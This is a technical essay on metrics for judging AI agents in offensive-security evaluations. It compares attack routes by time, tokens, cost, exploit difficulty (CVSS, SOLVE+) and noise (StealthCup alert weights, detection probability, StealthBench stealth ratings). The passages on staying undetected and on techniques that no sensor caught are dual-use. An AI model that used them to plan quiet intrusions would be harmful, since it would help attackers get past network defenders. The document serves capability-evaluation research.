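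Many security task sets include an estimate of how long a human expert would take. Researchers mostly use these estimates to measure how hard a task is, and the estimates are a poor guide to the minimum time needed. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to work out how a program functions without its source code, a task AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. Dividing the model's time by the human estimate gives a ratio of 0.014, so the capped efficiency score would be 1 even if the model had wasted most of its ten minutes.

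The times are also less reliable than they look. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of shorter tests and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimates 20 hours for The Last Ones, its 32-step range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research that worked with ten professional security experts. That is better than guessing, but ten is still a small group.

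*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) combined five task sets, with human completion times from half a second to 25 hours. Only one set had times recorded in real competitions. Peters, a software engineer, estimated most of the others with help from a language model, and relied on it more as the tasks became longer and more complex. He listed this reliance among the study's clear limitations.

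The recorded times are also flawed because each comes from the first team to solve the task, so it reflects the fastest competitors, who may have split up the work. If a team of four solved a task in two hours, they may have spent up to eight hours of labour on it. An agent that took four hours would have a ratio of 2.0 against the team's elapsed time and as little as 0.5 against its labour. Peters also used these times as reference points for estimating how long other tasks take. He accepted that this could help explain why his best models reached a 50% success rate only on six-minute tasks, compared with tasks of about an hour in a similar study of software engineering.

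Hack The Box, a company that runs security competitions, bases its times on a more typical competitor. It measures how long the median participant takes from first opening a task to submitting the answer, according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). That interval presumably includes meals, sleep and work on other tasks. The study also recalculated its results with different shares of the top human teams counted as experts. The results changed but stayed within a similar order of magnitude. That is precise enough to track long-term progress, but not to distinguish a ratio of 1.5 from one of 3.

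### What published times leave out

Singer and colleagues report that Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes on networks with no active defenders. They ran it five times per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per run. Incalmo was fastest on a network where it took over all 15 critical machines in 12 to 18 minutes, and slowest on the Equifax replica, where it copied data from all 48 databases. A figure caption in the paper gives a range of 14 to 70 minutes for obtaining everything of value, without explaining the difference.

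The paper counts a run as successful once the agent obtains a single critical machine or file, but the 54 minutes cover all 48 databases. Comparing that time with a reference route that stops at the first database would make the ratio far too high, because that route would be much shorter.

Like a limit on actions, the 75-minute limit caps the ratio of successful runs, but the cap differs between networks. It would be 75 ÷ 54 = 1.39 for the Equifax replica if the minimum there were 54 minutes, and 75 ÷ 12 = 6.25 for a network with a minimum of 12 minutes. Repeated work alone can use up much of the limit. The small model that infected 15 web servers twice still succeeded, although the repetition took 35 minutes.

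The Zero Energy times come from a range with stronger security controls and a different goal, so the difference between 54 minutes and 15.4 hours is weak evidence of which system was more efficient.

### Tokens and money

Token counts, like action counts, don't change when a provider is busy, so they are better than elapsed time for comparing two versions of an agent that use the same model. They work less well across models, because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model takes more computing power than one from a small model.

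Most agents resend the run's history to the model with every call, so input tokens can grow much faster than the number of calls. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the agent never shortens it, 60 calls use 1.83 million input tokens and 120 calls use 7.26 million, nearly four times as many. The most expensive Incalmo run used 5.75 million input tokens and only 60,000 output tokens.

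Evaluators can reduce this effect by counting only output tokens or giving input tokens a lower weight. Inspect supports both, and one formula in its manual counts input at 10%. Under that formula, the Incalmo run's total falls from 5.81 million tokens to 635,000. The weighting can change which of two agents ranks higher, so evaluators should publish it and keep the input and output counts separate.

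The token limit also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on short security puzzles were still solving more of them as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens, so a higher limit would have allowed more slow successes. Newer models also used fewer output tokens on the puzzles they solved, even when the comparison covered only puzzles that every model could solve.

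A scripted replay doesn't call a model, so for tokens and model fees C\* would be 0 and the ratio undefined. One solution is to give the agent's own model the written route, have it carry out the steps, and use its token count or fees as the reference. The ratio then shows how much finding the route and making mistakes added, compared with following instructions.

Money is the better measure when agents use different models, or when the question is who could afford an attack. But it depends on prices as well as on what the agent did. Singer and colleagues' runs with Gemini 2 Flash cost nothing, however many tokens they used, because they fell within a free tier. Providers may also discount text they have recently processed, which costs 10 to 20 times less than new input in the example prices in AISI's manual. Evaluators can deal with both problems by recording each type of token and applying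 one dated price list to every run, including old ones.

On Zero Energy, it makes little difference whether we measure time or money, because all three costs in the table come to about $10 an hour. The two measures diverge when an attacker runs many copies at once or pays a provider more for faster answers. In those cases, a defender should use time to estimate how long there is to react, and money to estimate how many attackers could pay for the attempt.

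Measuring in money also allows a comparison with human labour, but only with an assumed wage. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) uses €45, or $48.54, an hour. At that rate, the 20 hours of human work that AISI estimates for The Last Ones would cost about $970. Doubling the wage would halve the ratio of the agent's cost to the human cost, even though the attack stayed the same.

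## Weighing routes by exploit difficulty

Actions, minutes and money measure how much an agent used, but not how much skill its route required. A step of two actions may be a routine login or an exploit that only an expert could write. To take skill into account, evaluators need a difficulty score for every edge. The example network has such scores, from 0 to 10, but the earlier comparisons left them out.

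Adding the difficulty scores gives 7 for agent X, 5 for Y, 10 for Z and 8 for W. The ratios would be 1.40, 1.00, 2.00 and 1.60, which suggests that Z's route was twice as hard as the easiest one. That follows only if each point stands for the same amount of difficulty, so that one step with a score of 6 is as hard as two steps with a score of 3. Most difficulty scales don't work this way. Some only rank steps, so the gap in difficulty between scores of 2 and 3 may be much larger or smaller than the gap between 3 and 4. Others are roughly logarithmic, like earthquake magnitudes, so each extra point multiplies the difficulty.

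### CVSS as an edge weight

The most widely available scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how version 3 works. Three of its inputs concern the harm an attack does. Four concern exploitability: where the attacker has to be, whether the attack needs preparation, what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user has to do something. An eighth records whether the attack crosses a security boundary.

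The full score would be a bad edge weight because it rises when a vulnerability is easier to exploit, so the easiest attacks would be weighted as the hardest.

Evaluators could instead take only the exploitability part of the CVSS score and invert it. Version 3 calculates this part by multiplying four numbers, and the one for attack complexity is 0.77 if complexity is low and 0.44 if it is high. A high-complexity exploit would then be 0.77 ÷ 0.44 = 1.75 times as hard as a low-complexity one. But these numbers come from judgments of severity, not measurements of effort. Experts sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, and mathematicians fitted an equation to the result. Mell and colleagues point out that the specification never explains the constants. They also had 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS compare 66 common types of vulnerability. The equation's scores were on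 average only 0.13 points from the nearest scores fully consistent with the experts' opinions. This is good evidence that the equation captures the maintainers' view of severity, but not that it measures effort.

Two of the exploitability inputs also repeat information in the attack graph. If a step requires an ordinary user account, the route already includes the steps for getting one, so a penalty for needing it counts the same obstacle twice. The same is true of the attacker's position in the network. Attack complexity is the input closest to difficulty, but it has only two values. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, says that this was too coarse. Version 3.1 gave the same penalty to getting past a system's built-in protections as to repeating an attack until its timing works, although the first is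 much harder, and version 4 scores the two separately.

Version 4 scores are no better suited to addition. The maintainers grouped about 15 million possible descriptions of a vulnerability into 270 sets, had experts compare the sets, and ranked them with Elo, a method used to rank chess players. They then compressed the ranking into the 101 available scores, keeping the old boundaries between low, medium, high and critical. The gap between two sets in the Elo ranking predicts how often an expert would call one more severe than the other, but it doesn't measure how much more severe that set is.

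FIRST offers guidance for scoring attacks that chain several vulnerabilities, but it doesn't add the scores together. In its example, the chain gets its exploitability from the first vulnerability and its impact from the second. That makes sense for severity, but as a measure of a route's difficulty it would leave out the difficulty of the second step.

FIRST also warns that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Using it to measure an attacker's effort is even further from its intended use. CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, aims to avoid unjustified shifts from qualitative ratings to quantitative calculations when designing vulnerability management, and that goal applies here too. A step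 such as logging in with a stolen password may also have no CVSS score, since it needn't exploit a software vulnerability.

### Expert ratings and measured success rates

Experts can rate difficulty directly. *Introducing SOLVE* describes a system for scoring tasks that involve finding and exploiting a vulnerability. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber abilities, published the system in 2025. An evaluator answers set questions about a task, such as how much code there is to read and how complicated the flaw is, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

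Irregular compared the scores with results from a 2023 contest in which 1,424 teams solved at least one task. Over 16 tasks, the scores explained about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of teams that solved each task, and 72% for the logarithm of the time to the first solve. These two contest statistics explained only 88% of each other's variation, so a judged score could hardly have done much better. The fit to logarithms suggests that each extra point divides the number of successful teams by a roughly constant factor. The sample is small, though, and a few tasks were clear outliers.

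Judged scores also have a practical limit, because the judge has to know the solution before scoring it. On a range like Zero Energy, evaluators could score the steps only after an agent had found them.

Success rates avoid the problem of scale. Probabilities multiply along a route, so their logarithms add, and a step that works with probability p can have an edge weight of −ln p. Steps that work 90% and 50% of the time have weights of 0.11 and 0.69. Their total, 0.80, corresponds to a 45% chance that both work on the first try. The route with the lowest total is the most likely to succeed when every step gets a single attempt. If that route always works, its total is 0 and the agent's total can't be divided by it, so comparing the routes' probabilities directly is better. If the agent can retry, a better weight is the expected time t / p, where t is the time per attempt.

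Where trials aren't possible, evaluators have to estimate the probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to do this for attacks that make little or no use of AI. Such estimates reintroduce judgement, but there is at least a known rule for combining probabilities.

### How SOLVE+ combines difficulty scores

In September 2026, Irregular extended its system from single tasks to whole intrusions. *Introducing SOLVE+* (version 0.5) covers six capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security (staying hidden), social engineering, and planning and orchestration. Evaluators divide an attack into steps and use reference tables to score each step from 0 to 10 on the first five capabilities. In the table for the breadth of reconnaissance, for example, 0 means the task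 supplies the target's details and 10 means the target is hardened and actively counters reconnaissance.

If a step's capability scores are c₁, …, cₙ, its combined score is

step score = ln(Σ e^cᵢ − (n − 1))

Irregular explains that each point represents a "semi-exponential" increase in difficulty, so the highest score mostly determines the combined score. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security gets 3.2 overall, and one with two scores of 3.0 gets 3.7. Each capability that the step doesn't need scores 0 and contributes e⁰ = 1, which the term n − 1 cancels.

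The same formula combines the step scores into a score for the whole attack, and evaluators then add one fifth of the orchestration score. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise that the research organisation MITRE based on public reports about APT29, an espionage group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The two hardest steps score 3.4 and 3.0, and one of the easiest scores 0.8. Orchestration scores 4.2, which adds 0.84 and brings the total to 5.4.

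Every step in this exercise falls in the band that Irregular considers within a newcomer's reach, which ends at 3.9. The total falls in the next band, for experienced researchers, and would do so even without orchestration, because the ten steps alone combine to about 4.56.

### A weight that adds

Irregular presents the formula as a way to score a scenario, but it also yields an edge weight. Let D be the combined score. Taking exponentials of both sides gives

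e^D = Σ e^cᵢ − n + 1

and subtracting 1 gives

e^D − 1 = Σ (e^cᵢ − 1)

If each edge with score c has the weight e^c − 1, the weights add up along a route. A step with a score of 0 has a weight of 0, and no weight is negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm finds the easiest route. Evaluators get the same result whether they combine the capabilities within each step first or put all the scores into one sum.

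Under these weights, a step with a score of 6 counts as much as 21 steps with a score of 3. In the APT29 exercise, the step scoring 3.4 has a weight of 29.0, and the step scoring 0.8 has a weight of 1.2. The two hardest of the ten steps account for about half the total weight.

The orchestration term can't be part of any edge weight, because it describes how hard it is to coordinate the whole operation and Irregular scores it once per scenario. If all routes through a network share one orchestration score, evaluators can leave it out of the ratio. If they score it for each route, they have to list the easiest few routes by edge weight and then add the term to each, which can change the order. In the example network, X's route has a combined score of 4.30 without orchestration, and W's has 3.82. If W's longer route scored 3 points higher than X's on orchestration, it would gain 0.6 relative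 to X's and become the harder route.

SOLVE+ scores also include the work of gathering information, which a scripted replay leaves out. If one search of the network supplies information for several steps, it should have its own edge so that the same work isn't counted several times. The scores also include operational security, so evaluators who separately weigh routes by noise should leave it out of the difficulty scores to avoid counting stealth twice.

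### Three totals for the example network

The table treats the example's scores as SOLVE+ step scores and compares the plain sum, the hardest single step, and the sum of e^c − 1.

| Agent | Step scores | Plain sum | Ratio | Hardest step | Sum of e^c − 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 4 | 7 | 1.40 | 4 | 72.7 | 2.85 |
| Y | 2, 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 3 | 25.5 | 1.00 |
| Z | 7, 3 | 10 | 2.00 | 7 | 1,114.7 | 43.8 |
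| W | 3, 2, 3 | 8 | 1.60 | 3 | 44.6 | 1.75 |

Y's route is the easiest by every method, though W's ties with it when routes are scored by their hardest step. X and W swap ranks between the two ratio columns. W's route has one more step than X's, which raises its plain sum, but X's includes a step scored 4, which outweighs all three of W's steps in the other column. Z's route goes from 2 times the optimum to 44 times.

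A route's hardest step determines how skilled an attacker must be to take it. An attacker who can't manage steps rated above 3 can still reach G through B. Evaluators can find the lowest skill level needed to reach G with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that keeps the larger of the route's difficulty so far and the next step's difficulty, instead of adding them.

Only the route should count toward a difficulty ratio. Agent V took Y's route but repeated some steps, and a step doesn't become harder because an agent does it twice. V's ratio should therefore be 1.00, the same as Y's. V's totals for actions, minutes and alerts already include the repeated work.

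### How much the ratio depends on the scale

The figure of 44 depends on assuming that each point multiplies difficulty by e, or about 2.72. Irregular's term "semi-exponential" is not that precise, and other factors are just as defensible. If each point multiplies difficulty by b, the edge weight is b^c − 1.

| Factor per point (b) | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
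| 2 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 13.4 | 1.70 |
| 2.72 | 2.85 | 1.00 | 43.8 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1.00 | 211 | 1.81 |

The ratios approach those of the plain sum as b approaches 1. With larger values of b, the hardest step counts for more, until it almost entirely determines the ratios. The order Y, W, X, Z holds for any b above about 1.32, so it is fairly reliable. Z's ratio could be 13 or 211, and the published scoring rules don't determine which. Evaluators who have measured how much effort steps with different scores take could estimate b from their data.

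Errors in the scores also affect the ratios. If the step from S to C should have scored 6.5 or 7.5 instead of 7, Z's ratio would be 27 or 72. An error can also change the order. If the step from B to G scored 4 instead of 3, X's ratio would be 1.21 and W's 1.32, so X would be ahead again. Irregular requires a second person to review the scores before it uses a new scenario, which should catch the larger errors, but it is hard to score to within half a point on a subjective scale.

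A route's total weight also depends on how finely the evaluators divide the attack. If they split a step with a score of 3 into two halves, each half would need a score of 2.36 to leave the total unchanged. A scorer who thinks each half is only a little easier than the whole might give both 2.8, which raises the weight from 19.1 to 30.9. The same scores would raise the plain sum from 3 to 5.6, a larger proportional increase than with exponential weights.

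With so much uncertainty, a ratio of 43.8 is too precise. It is better to report the order of the routes, the hardest step on each, and the range of ratios under two or three values of b. Irregular warned in its earlier announcement of SOLVE+ that even the single combined score may be misleading, because attacks with similar totals can require quite different skills.

### Is difficulty a cost?

Agent Z has by far the worst difficulty ratio, but it is also the only agent that completed a step with a score of 7, which is expert level in Irregular's bands. Irregular takes this kind of result as a sign that the model could give expert-level capability to whoever runs it, and by that reasoning Z is the most worrying agent.

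Both interpretations are reasonable, because a high ratio means that an easier route existed and a high score on a completed step means that the agent could do something hard. An evaluator who publishes only the ratio would rank the most capable agent last.

A weak agent can also get a perfect ratio. An agent that can't manage any exploit harder than 3 can succeed only by an easy route, and on this network it could score 1.00. An expert agent that compared the routes and chose an easy one could get the same score. Evaluators can tell the two apart by closing the easy routes and running both agents again. In this example, they would remove A and B, leaving only the route through C.

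Another reason to doubt that difficulty should count toward a route's total is that evaluators can measure its effects directly. If a step is hard for an agent, the agent should need more attempts, time or tokens to complete it, or should fail more often. Z reached the goal in 4 actions, fewer than any other agent, and its hard step took 2 of them. That step also took 60 minutes, which the time ratio already includes. A difficulty score can still warn evaluators that a success may have been lucky. If the hard step works only one time in five, a single successful run doesn't show this, and the score gives evaluators a reason to run the agent again. After enough runs, the pass rate gives the same information more reliably.

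Difficulty therefore works better as a description of the route than as a weight on its steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the set of tests that SOLVE+ grew out of, partly takes this approach. Its attack trees record which capabilities each node requires, and its metrics include how far a model's choices diverge from an optimal policy. The published description gives no formula for that divergence, but it separates the quality of an agent's decisions from the capabilities the steps require.

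### Hard for people, easy for models

SOLVE+ scores rate difficulty relative to human skill, from newcomers to top experts. Irregular chose human skill because difficulty for models is a less established concept. When it introduced SOLVE, it had already conceded that the two might come to "significantly diverge", and in places they have. For example, GPT-5.5 took ten minutes to solve a task estimated to take a human expert 12 hours. If the step from S to C were also much easier for the model, it might score 7 for a person and 2 for the model. Z's route would then be exactly as easy as Y's, and its ratio would fall from 43.8 to 1.00.

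The same login is harder for a model at the end of a long run than at the start, because the model becomes less accurate as its context fills. Deng and colleagues found that a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when its context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. People don't have this problem in the same form. A fixed edge weight can't represent the login's difficulty for a model, since it depends on what the agent did before.

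Long routes may be harder for models than their individual steps suggest. Deng and colleagues found that better tools resolved 68% of failures on tasks of one to three steps. On a network where attacks took five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted whatever the tools, mostly because the agents lost track of information or pursued the wrong path. Current models probably cope better than the older ones they studied. Still, length has little effect on a route's total under the exponential weights, and SOLVE+ accounts for it mainly through the orchestration score, which is the only score not assigned to any edge.

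Evaluators can measure how difficult steps are for a model by placing a fresh agent at each position in the graph, asking it to complete one step, and recording how often it succeeds. These success rates apply only to that model starting with an empty context, and they will go out of date as models improve. Updating them with every new model also changes C\*, so old and new ratios are no longer comparable. It is safer to keep one named model as the standard for each version of the graph.

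### Agents that plan by difficulty

Some agents estimate difficulty themselves to decide what to try next. PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues built, calculates a difficulty index for each branch of its plan:

index = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

Here H is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 across the branches still open, and E is the strength of the evidence that the branch will work. C is the share of the context already used (elsewhere, C is the agent's cost), and S is the success rate on the branch so far. When the index is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information, and when it is below 0.3, the agent attacks. In between, the language model decides. If the index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops the branch.

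Suppose a branch has H = 0.5, E = 0.8, C = 0.3 and S = 0.5. Its index is 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.37. After some failed attempts, C has risen to 0.7 and S has fallen to 0.2, so the index is 0.51, although nothing in the network has changed. An agent needs an index that responds to its own attempts when deciding whether to give up, but such an index can't serve as an edge weight, because two agents with different histories would get different values at the same point in the same network.

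Difficulty estimates can also guide an agent even when they are too inaccurate to grade its route. In a pilot study of 50 runs, the model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, which is a lot for attacks of five to ten steps. But the estimates ranked branches in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71, and the agent uses only their relative size. Changing the four weights in the formula changed task completion by no more than 3%. In a controlled comparison, giving agents difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning and memory failures from 58% to 27%.

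In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) use effort for a similar purpose. Their system, Generative Cut-the-Rope, uses a language model to turn an agent's log into an attack graph and gives the edges an effort score. It then works out the best strategies for an attacker and a defender on that graph, and adds a summary to the agent's instructions. In 44 runs on one test, success rose from 20.0% to 42.9% with summaries written by a language model. The result is encouraging, but 44 runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

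The effort score combines messages, tokens and money. For messages, the formula is 1 − (m − 1) / (J − 1), where m is the number of messages between a point in the log and the next vulnerability, and J is the number in the whole log. In a log of 101 messages, a distance of 11 gives 0.90 and a distance of 51 gives 0.50, so a higher score means less effort. The paper's comparison table is consistent with this, but its text describes a higher score as more effort. An evaluator who followed the text and searched for the route with the lowest total would favor the most laborious steps.

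Even with the direction corrected, the score would be an unfair grade because the length of the agent's own log is in the denominator. If one agent's log has 21 messages and another's has 101, a distance of 11 messages scores 0.50 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The second agent would look more efficient on that step only because it wrote more messages elsewhere.

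## Weighing routes by noise

Noise is how visible an attack is to a network's defenders. Difficulty scores such as SOLVE+ can include the skill needed to stay hidden, but noise concerns what defenders notice. Evaluators can count the alerts an attack sets off, estimate the probability that defenders detect it, or have a judge read the log and rate the noise. These methods measure different things, and only the first two give weights that can be added along a route.

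### Counting alerts by severity

The Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) runs StealthCup, a hacking competition that rewards the quietest team. The paper *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first event, in which 12 teams with 52 participants in total each attacked their own copy of the same network. Each copy had 13 servers and some simulated industrial equipment. Teams had to gain administrative control of the office network and, for a harder second objective, push an industrial controller into an unsafe state.

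Every alert added penalty points to a team's score:

P = Σₖ Σₛ wₖₛ · aₖₛ

Here aₖₛ is the number of alerts of severity s from detection system k, and wₖₛ is the weight of one such alert. The paper gives the weights for two open-source systems: Wazuh, which monitors individual machines, and Suricata, which monitors network traffic.

| Severity | Wazuh | Suricata |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 50 | 500 |
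| High | 3 | 30 |
| Medium | 1 | 20 |
| Low | 0.05 | 10 |

The weights differ because the systems use the same severity labels for different things. Wazuh raises a low-severity alert for events as ordinary as a successful login, so 200 of them count as much as one low-severity alert from Suricata.

The penalty is a sum, so evaluators can use it as an edge weight. They carry out each step on its own, add up its penalty points, and run Dijkstra's algorithm on the resulting weights. A step that triggers alerts in two systems counts twice, which is reasonable if two alerts make a response more likely.

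The organisers set the weights by judgement, and the weights can affect which agent looks quieter. Suppose one agent sets off a single critical Wazuh alert, for 50 points, and another sets off six low-severity Suricata alerts, for 60. The first agent looks quieter, but if Suricata's weights were half as large, the second would score 30 and look quieter instead.

A simpler rule would count only severe alerts. AIT's *STEALTHCUP 2026 / HACKFEST QUÉBEC / 31.10.2026* (2026) announces that the team with the "fewest severe detections" wins. Under that rule, a team with 60 medium Wazuh alerts would beat a team with one critical alert, although the 2025 weights put the second team ahead. CTFtime, a calendar of hacking competitions, described the 2025 event in nearly the same words, so the phrase may just be shorthand for the weighted total.

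Kern and colleagues plot the teams' scores on a logarithmic chart without listing the numbers, but they report the main rankings. Eight teams took over the office network, and Team 6 did so with the lowest penalty. Team 2 had the highest penalty of the eight, so a ranking by noise alone would have put it last, but it won the overall competition because it was the only one to reach the industrial objective in regular play.

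These scores also come from rehearsed attacks. Teams saw their alerts in near-real time and could reset both the network and their score. The first reset carried no penalty, but later ones multiplied the final penalty. Under AIT's *Rules of Engagement*, the score froze once a team reached an objective and had it verified, so alerts from abandoned attempts didn't count directly. Of the eight successful teams, all but Team 6 reset at least once. An AI agent's first attempt on an unfamiliar network would therefore look unfairly noisy beside most of these scores. The alerts from each team's first attempt would be a fairer human comparison.

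### How much the count depends on the sensors

Of the 32 attack techniques the teams used, 11 set off no alert in any of the seven configurations that Kern and colleagues examined. The configurations covered four products, some with both standard and custom rules. Before the event, the organisers had tested their planned attacks and confirmed that the custom rules for Wazuh and Suricata detected all of them. The participants then carried out attacks in ways the rules didn't cover.

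An alert count therefore depends on the sensors as well as the attacker. A technique that no sensor detects has a weight of 0 on this network, but it may have a high weight on a network with different rules. Even within StealthCup, the same command set off an alert when run through one tool but not when run through another, so giving each edge a single weight means assuming a particular way of carrying out the step. Evaluators should record that assumption, along with the version and rules of every sensor.

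Evaluators can use recorded data to test how much the sensors matter. Landauer (2023) describes a data set of one multi-step attack, run with varying parameters in eight simulated environments. The data set includes alerts from three detection systems for the same activity. Evaluators who keep the network traffic and machine logs from their own runs can rescore old agents after changing a sensor. But the recordings can't show what an agent would have done differently if it had been able to see the new sensor's alerts.

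False alerts are another problem. Kern and colleagues state in their abstract that more than 90% of the open-source systems' alerts were false, but their table supports this only for Wazuh, and only for two of the three teams they analysed.

| Detection system | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|
| Wazuh | 68–95% |
| Suricata | 0–14% |
| Commercial system on machines | 0% |
| Commercial system on the network | 22–33% |

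They found these shares by labelling every alert by hand on a five-point scale, from certainly an attack to certainly benign. The low weights limit how much low-severity alerts can distort the score. A thousand of them from Wazuh add 50 points, the same as one critical alert.

Without such weights, false alerts can distort the ratio badly, because they build up over time whatever the agent does. This could happen in the example network if the sensors raised one false alert every ten minutes and the evaluators attributed each one to the agent.

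| Agent | Minutes | Alerts caused | Cost ratio | Alerts counted | Cost ratio with false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 12 | 6.00 | 15 | 1.50 |
| Y | 80 | 2 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Z | 90 | 3 | 1.50 | 12 | 1.20 |
| W | 70 | 7 | 3.50 | 14 | 1.40 |

X's ratio falls from 6.00 to 1.50 because the slower agents pick up more false alerts. With one false alert every five minutes, X and Y would tie at 18, and at any higher rate X, the noisiest agent, would have the lowest count. Evaluators can correct for this by leaving the network idle for as long as the run lasted and subtracting the alerts that appear. Labelling each alert is more accurate but takes much more work. StealthCup had no simulated users, and a network with real activity would probably produce more false alerts.

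### Probability of detection

A defender may care less about the number of alerts than about whether anyone notices the attack at all. Suppose step i has a probability pᵢ of being noticed, and the steps are independent. The attack goes unnoticed only if every step does, so the probability P that defenders detect it somewhere along the route satisfies

1 − P = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

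−ln(1 − P) = Σ −ln(1 − pᵢ)

Each edge can therefore have the weight −ln(1 − p). The weight is 0 for a step with no chance of detection and grows without limit as p approaches 1. It is never negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight, which is also the route least likely to be detected.

| Route | Probability of detection | Total log weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps at 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
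| Two steps at 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Ratio | 3.9 | 6.6 |

Both columns show the same route as quieter, but by different ratios. The ratio of probabilities is limited because no probability exceeds 1. When the quietest route has a 0.19 chance of detection, even an agent that defenders are certain to notice has a ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.19 = 5.3. The ratio of log weights has no such limit. If detections occur at random along the route, the log weight is the average number of detections, so a ratio of 6.6 means 6.6 times as many detections on average. For very small probabilities, the two ratios are nearly equal.

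Counting alerts is equivalent to using log weights, provided that defenders are equally likely to follow up every alert, independently of the others. Suppose that probability is 0.1. X's 12 alerts then give a detection probability of 1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, and Y's 2 alerts give 0.19. The ratio of these probabilities is 3.8, but the ratio of log weights is 6, the same as the ratio of alerts. The ratio of log weights would be 6 for any other probability of follow-up too.

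The log weights are better for finding the quietest route, but the probabilities are easier to understand in a published result. A network's owner learns more from "Detected in 75% of runs, against a minimum of 19%" than from either ratio.

Retries need some care. Suppose a step succeeds half the time and each attempt has a 0.1 chance of being noticed, whether or not it succeeds. If u is the probability of eventually succeeding unnoticed, then

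u = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5u), which gives u = 0.82.

The step's detection probability is therefore 0.18, not 0.10. Multiplying the log weight by the expected number of attempts, which is two, would give 0.19. That shortcut is close enough here, but it always overestimates the probability.

### When detections are not independent

The independence assumption is often wrong because one sensor may watch several steps. If the sensor is badly configured, it misses all of them, and if it works, it may catch them all. If two steps each have a 0.5 chance of detection and the same fault determines both outcomes, the chance of detecting at least one is 0.5, not the 0.75 that independence would give.

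If the steps aren't assumed to be independent, the combined probability is at least the largest of the individual probabilities and at most their sum (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). For two steps at 0.5 the range is 0.5 to 1, and for two steps at 0.1 it is 0.1 to 0.2. The ratio of 3.9 could then be anything from 2.5 to 10.

The quietest route can change as well. If detections are independent, a route with two steps at 0.3 has a detection probability of 0.51, so a route with a single step at 0.4 is quieter. But if one sensor detects either both of the 0.3 steps or neither, the two-step route's probability is 0.30, which makes it the quieter route. Dijkstra's algorithm can't account for this dependence because it adds a separate weight for each edge. Evaluators can find the few routes with the lowest totals, run each one from start to finish many times, and count how often the defenders notice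 it. This measures P for the whole route without any assumption about its steps.

Dependence between steps can also raise the combined probability of detection. A defender may ignore one odd login but investigate after the third, so the third is more likely to be detected than it would be on its own. The route's noise is then greater than the sum of its steps' noise measured separately.

On a fixed test network, many detection probabilities may be close to 0 or 1, because a sensor with a fixed rule responds the same way to the same activity every time. A probability such as 0.5 then mostly reflects uncertainty about which sensors a different network has. Repeating a step on one network won't show how often it would be detected across networks. Evaluators would have to try the step under several sensor configurations and state which ones they used.

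### Ratings from a panel of judges

A judge can rate an agent's log even when the test network has no sensors. In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) had language models rate the logs of 8 agent models on 14 small tasks, which were based on mistakes that agents had made in real security work. They planned 560 runs, five for each model on each task, and had 771 usable ones after repeating some to replace failures.

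The models GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 served as judges. Each judge read the full log, applied a set of criteria for the task, and gave a verdict of pass or fail and a score from 0 to 1. The majority verdict determined whether the agent counted as stealthy, and its final score was the average of the three scores.

The table shows how often each model solved its task and how often it did so with a passing verdict. The last column is recalculated from the paper's task-by-task results, with every task weighted equally.

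| Model | Runs | Solved | Solved and passed | Solved and passed, tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 81.2% | 53.8% | 45.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 91.9% | 52.5% | 43.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 86.6% | 50.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 65.2% | 41.1% | 34.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 47.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 58.6% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 63.8% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
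| Trinity Large | 115 | 40.9% | 34.8% | 29.5% |

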